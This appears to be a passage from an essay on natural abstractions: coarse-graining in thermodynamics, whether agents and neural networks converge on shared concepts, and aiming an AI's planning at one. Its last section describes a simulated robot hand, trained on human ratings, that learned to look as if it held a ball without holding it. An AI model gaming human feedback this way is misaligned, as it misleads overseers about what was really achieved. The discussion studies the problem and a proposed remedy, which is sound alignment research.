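The main philosophical objection is that even thermodynamics, the best example of a natural summary, depends partly on a choice by the observer. The entropy of a gas measures how many microstates belong to its macrostate. But positions and velocities vary continuously, so a physicist has to divide them into cells before counting, and the motion of the molecules doesn't determine which cells or macrostates to use. In an isolated gas, entropy calculated from the exact probability distribution over microstates never increases; it increases only after coarse-graining.

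The choice of macrostates is a more serious problem than the size of the cells, because changing the cell size only adds a constant to the entropy. Wentworth's gas example suggests a reply. An observer can group the microstates however she likes, but the behavior of the gas determines whether her grouping is useful for prediction. If she records which molecules started on the left, collisions will soon make her records useless for predicting what the gas will do.

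This seems right once the time and the thing to be predicted are fixed, but these may differ from person to person. If somebody opens a bottle of perfume in one corner of a room, the perfume's location matters a great deal for the next minute and not at all the next day. So there may be no single natural summary of the room, though there may be one for each question about it.

Alfred Harwood argues in *Abstractions are not Natural* that minds share concepts mostly because the minds are similar. In his example, a player moves around a six-by-six grid, turning pixels black or white. One player scores for black pixels in the top half and white ones in the bottom half. If its program has to be short, it will probably learn the categories "top half" and "bottom half". With unlimited memory, it could use a separate rule for each of the 36 pixels and never form the categories. Another player scores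 for a white border and a black centre, so it will learn "border" and "centre" instead, and neither pair of categories subdivides the other.

Wentworth replied that the hypothesis is about agents with general abilities. In his view, an environment has a definite set of natural abstractions. A weak or specialised agent may use only some of them, but a very capable one will need nearly all. For example, humans can't see infrared light, but they found the concept useful as their abilities grew. He agreed that it would count against the hypothesis if capable agents with different goals or constraints failed to converge on the same abstractions.

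Harwood's game is also unusual because its pixels start at random and don't affect one another. No pixel carries information about any other, so there is nothing for a natural latent to summarise. The game shows that a goal can produce concepts where the world provides none. A good test of the hypothesis would use agents with different goals in a world that has some structure of its own.

A summary can also be natural without mattering to anyone. The balance of salts in Armstrong's bucket of water is a natural summary because it is conserved, but Krakovna's coarsest grouping that respects the true reward would include it only if somebody cared about it.

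### Do neural networks converge?

Wentworth and Lorell cite evidence that different neural networks develop similar representations. A strong version of this claim, the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, is that networks converge on a common representation of reality as they become more capable.

Recent work supports a weaker claim. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that the usual similarity measures rise as networks get larger, even without any real convergence. When they corrected for this by comparing each score with the scores expected by chance, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared. Networks trained on different kinds of data, such as images and text, still agreed to a significant degree on which items are close neighbours, but not on how far apart they are.

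Two networks can agree on which items are nearest neighbours but disagree widely on the distances between them. If one network places three items at 0, 1 and 3 on a line and another places them at 0, 1 and 100, each item has the same nearest neighbour in both. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes neighbour overlap as one of the weaker kinds of agreement, while the Platonic hypothesis claims the strongest. The actual degree of agreement may lie somewhere between the two. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that earlier comparisons of local and global measures changed two things at once, because the local measures used relations between items while the global ones also depended on exact geometry.

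None of this settles whether networks share human concepts. A network could have the kind of atomic features that Peng, Kleinberg and Garg propose without those features matching the ones that people or other networks use. Nearly all of these networks also learned from photographs and text that people produced, so they may agree because people had already decided what to photograph and write about. This matters less for understanding today's models, because training on human data is itself a reason to expect them to share our concepts, but it matters more for an AI that learns mainly from its own experiments.

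### Pointing an AI at a shared concept

Even if an AI has our concept of a tree, getting it to protect trees is a separate problem. Wentworth's plan is to look through an AI's internal concepts for a suitable goal and then redirect the AI's planning towards it. He says this requires a much better understanding of abstraction. The theory of natural latents describes what information a concept should contain, but not how a network will represent it.

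A commenter on *The Plan − 2025 Update* objected to both halves of the plan. They argued that concepts such as love and humour may depend on how human minds work, so an AI with a different kind of mind might not find them natural. The way our values would develop as we learned more may also depend on our minds. The commenter also found it hard to imagine how anyone would point the AI's planning at such a concept, even if the AI had learned it.

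Sharing more concepts with an AI can even make it harder to point to the one we mean. Lang and Forré describe an experiment in which people trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball by rating videos of its attempts. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but looked as if it was holding it, and people rated those attempts highly. A capable AI could have one concept for "the hand is holding the ball" and another for "the hand looks to people as if it is holding the ball". We understand both, but the second fits the ratings better.

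Lang and Forré's remedy is to treat each rating as a judgment about what the person believed she saw. If she thought the hand was holding the ball, her high rating is evidence that she wants the ball held, and the AI should try to hold it. This requires a good model of her beliefs. Someone would have to check that model on cases where people can find out what really happened, for example by viewing the hand from another angle.
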